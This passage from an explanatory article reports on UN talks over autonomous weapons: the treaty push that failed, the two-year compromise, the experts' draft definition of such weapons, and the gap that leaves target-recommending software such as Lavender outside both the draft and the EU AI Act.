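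Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Decisions require consensus, so any country could block the proposal. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Russia still objected after an all-night session.

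The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call in October to negotiate an instrument.

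Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without waiting for consensus, as countries did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they could stay out of this one too.

The experts' draft of June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by the person operating them. It excludes a system if the people responsible for the attack choose the specific target or group of targets. Some delegations worry that an army could avoid the rules by having someone routinely approve whatever the machine proposes. Sari considers this a valid concern and would define target selection more broadly. But he would exclude software that only recommends targets, because it isn't a weapon.

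A system like Lavender would therefore fall outside both the draft and the AI Act. The law of war would still apply to each attack, but neither document would require an officer to spend more than 20 seconds checking a name.
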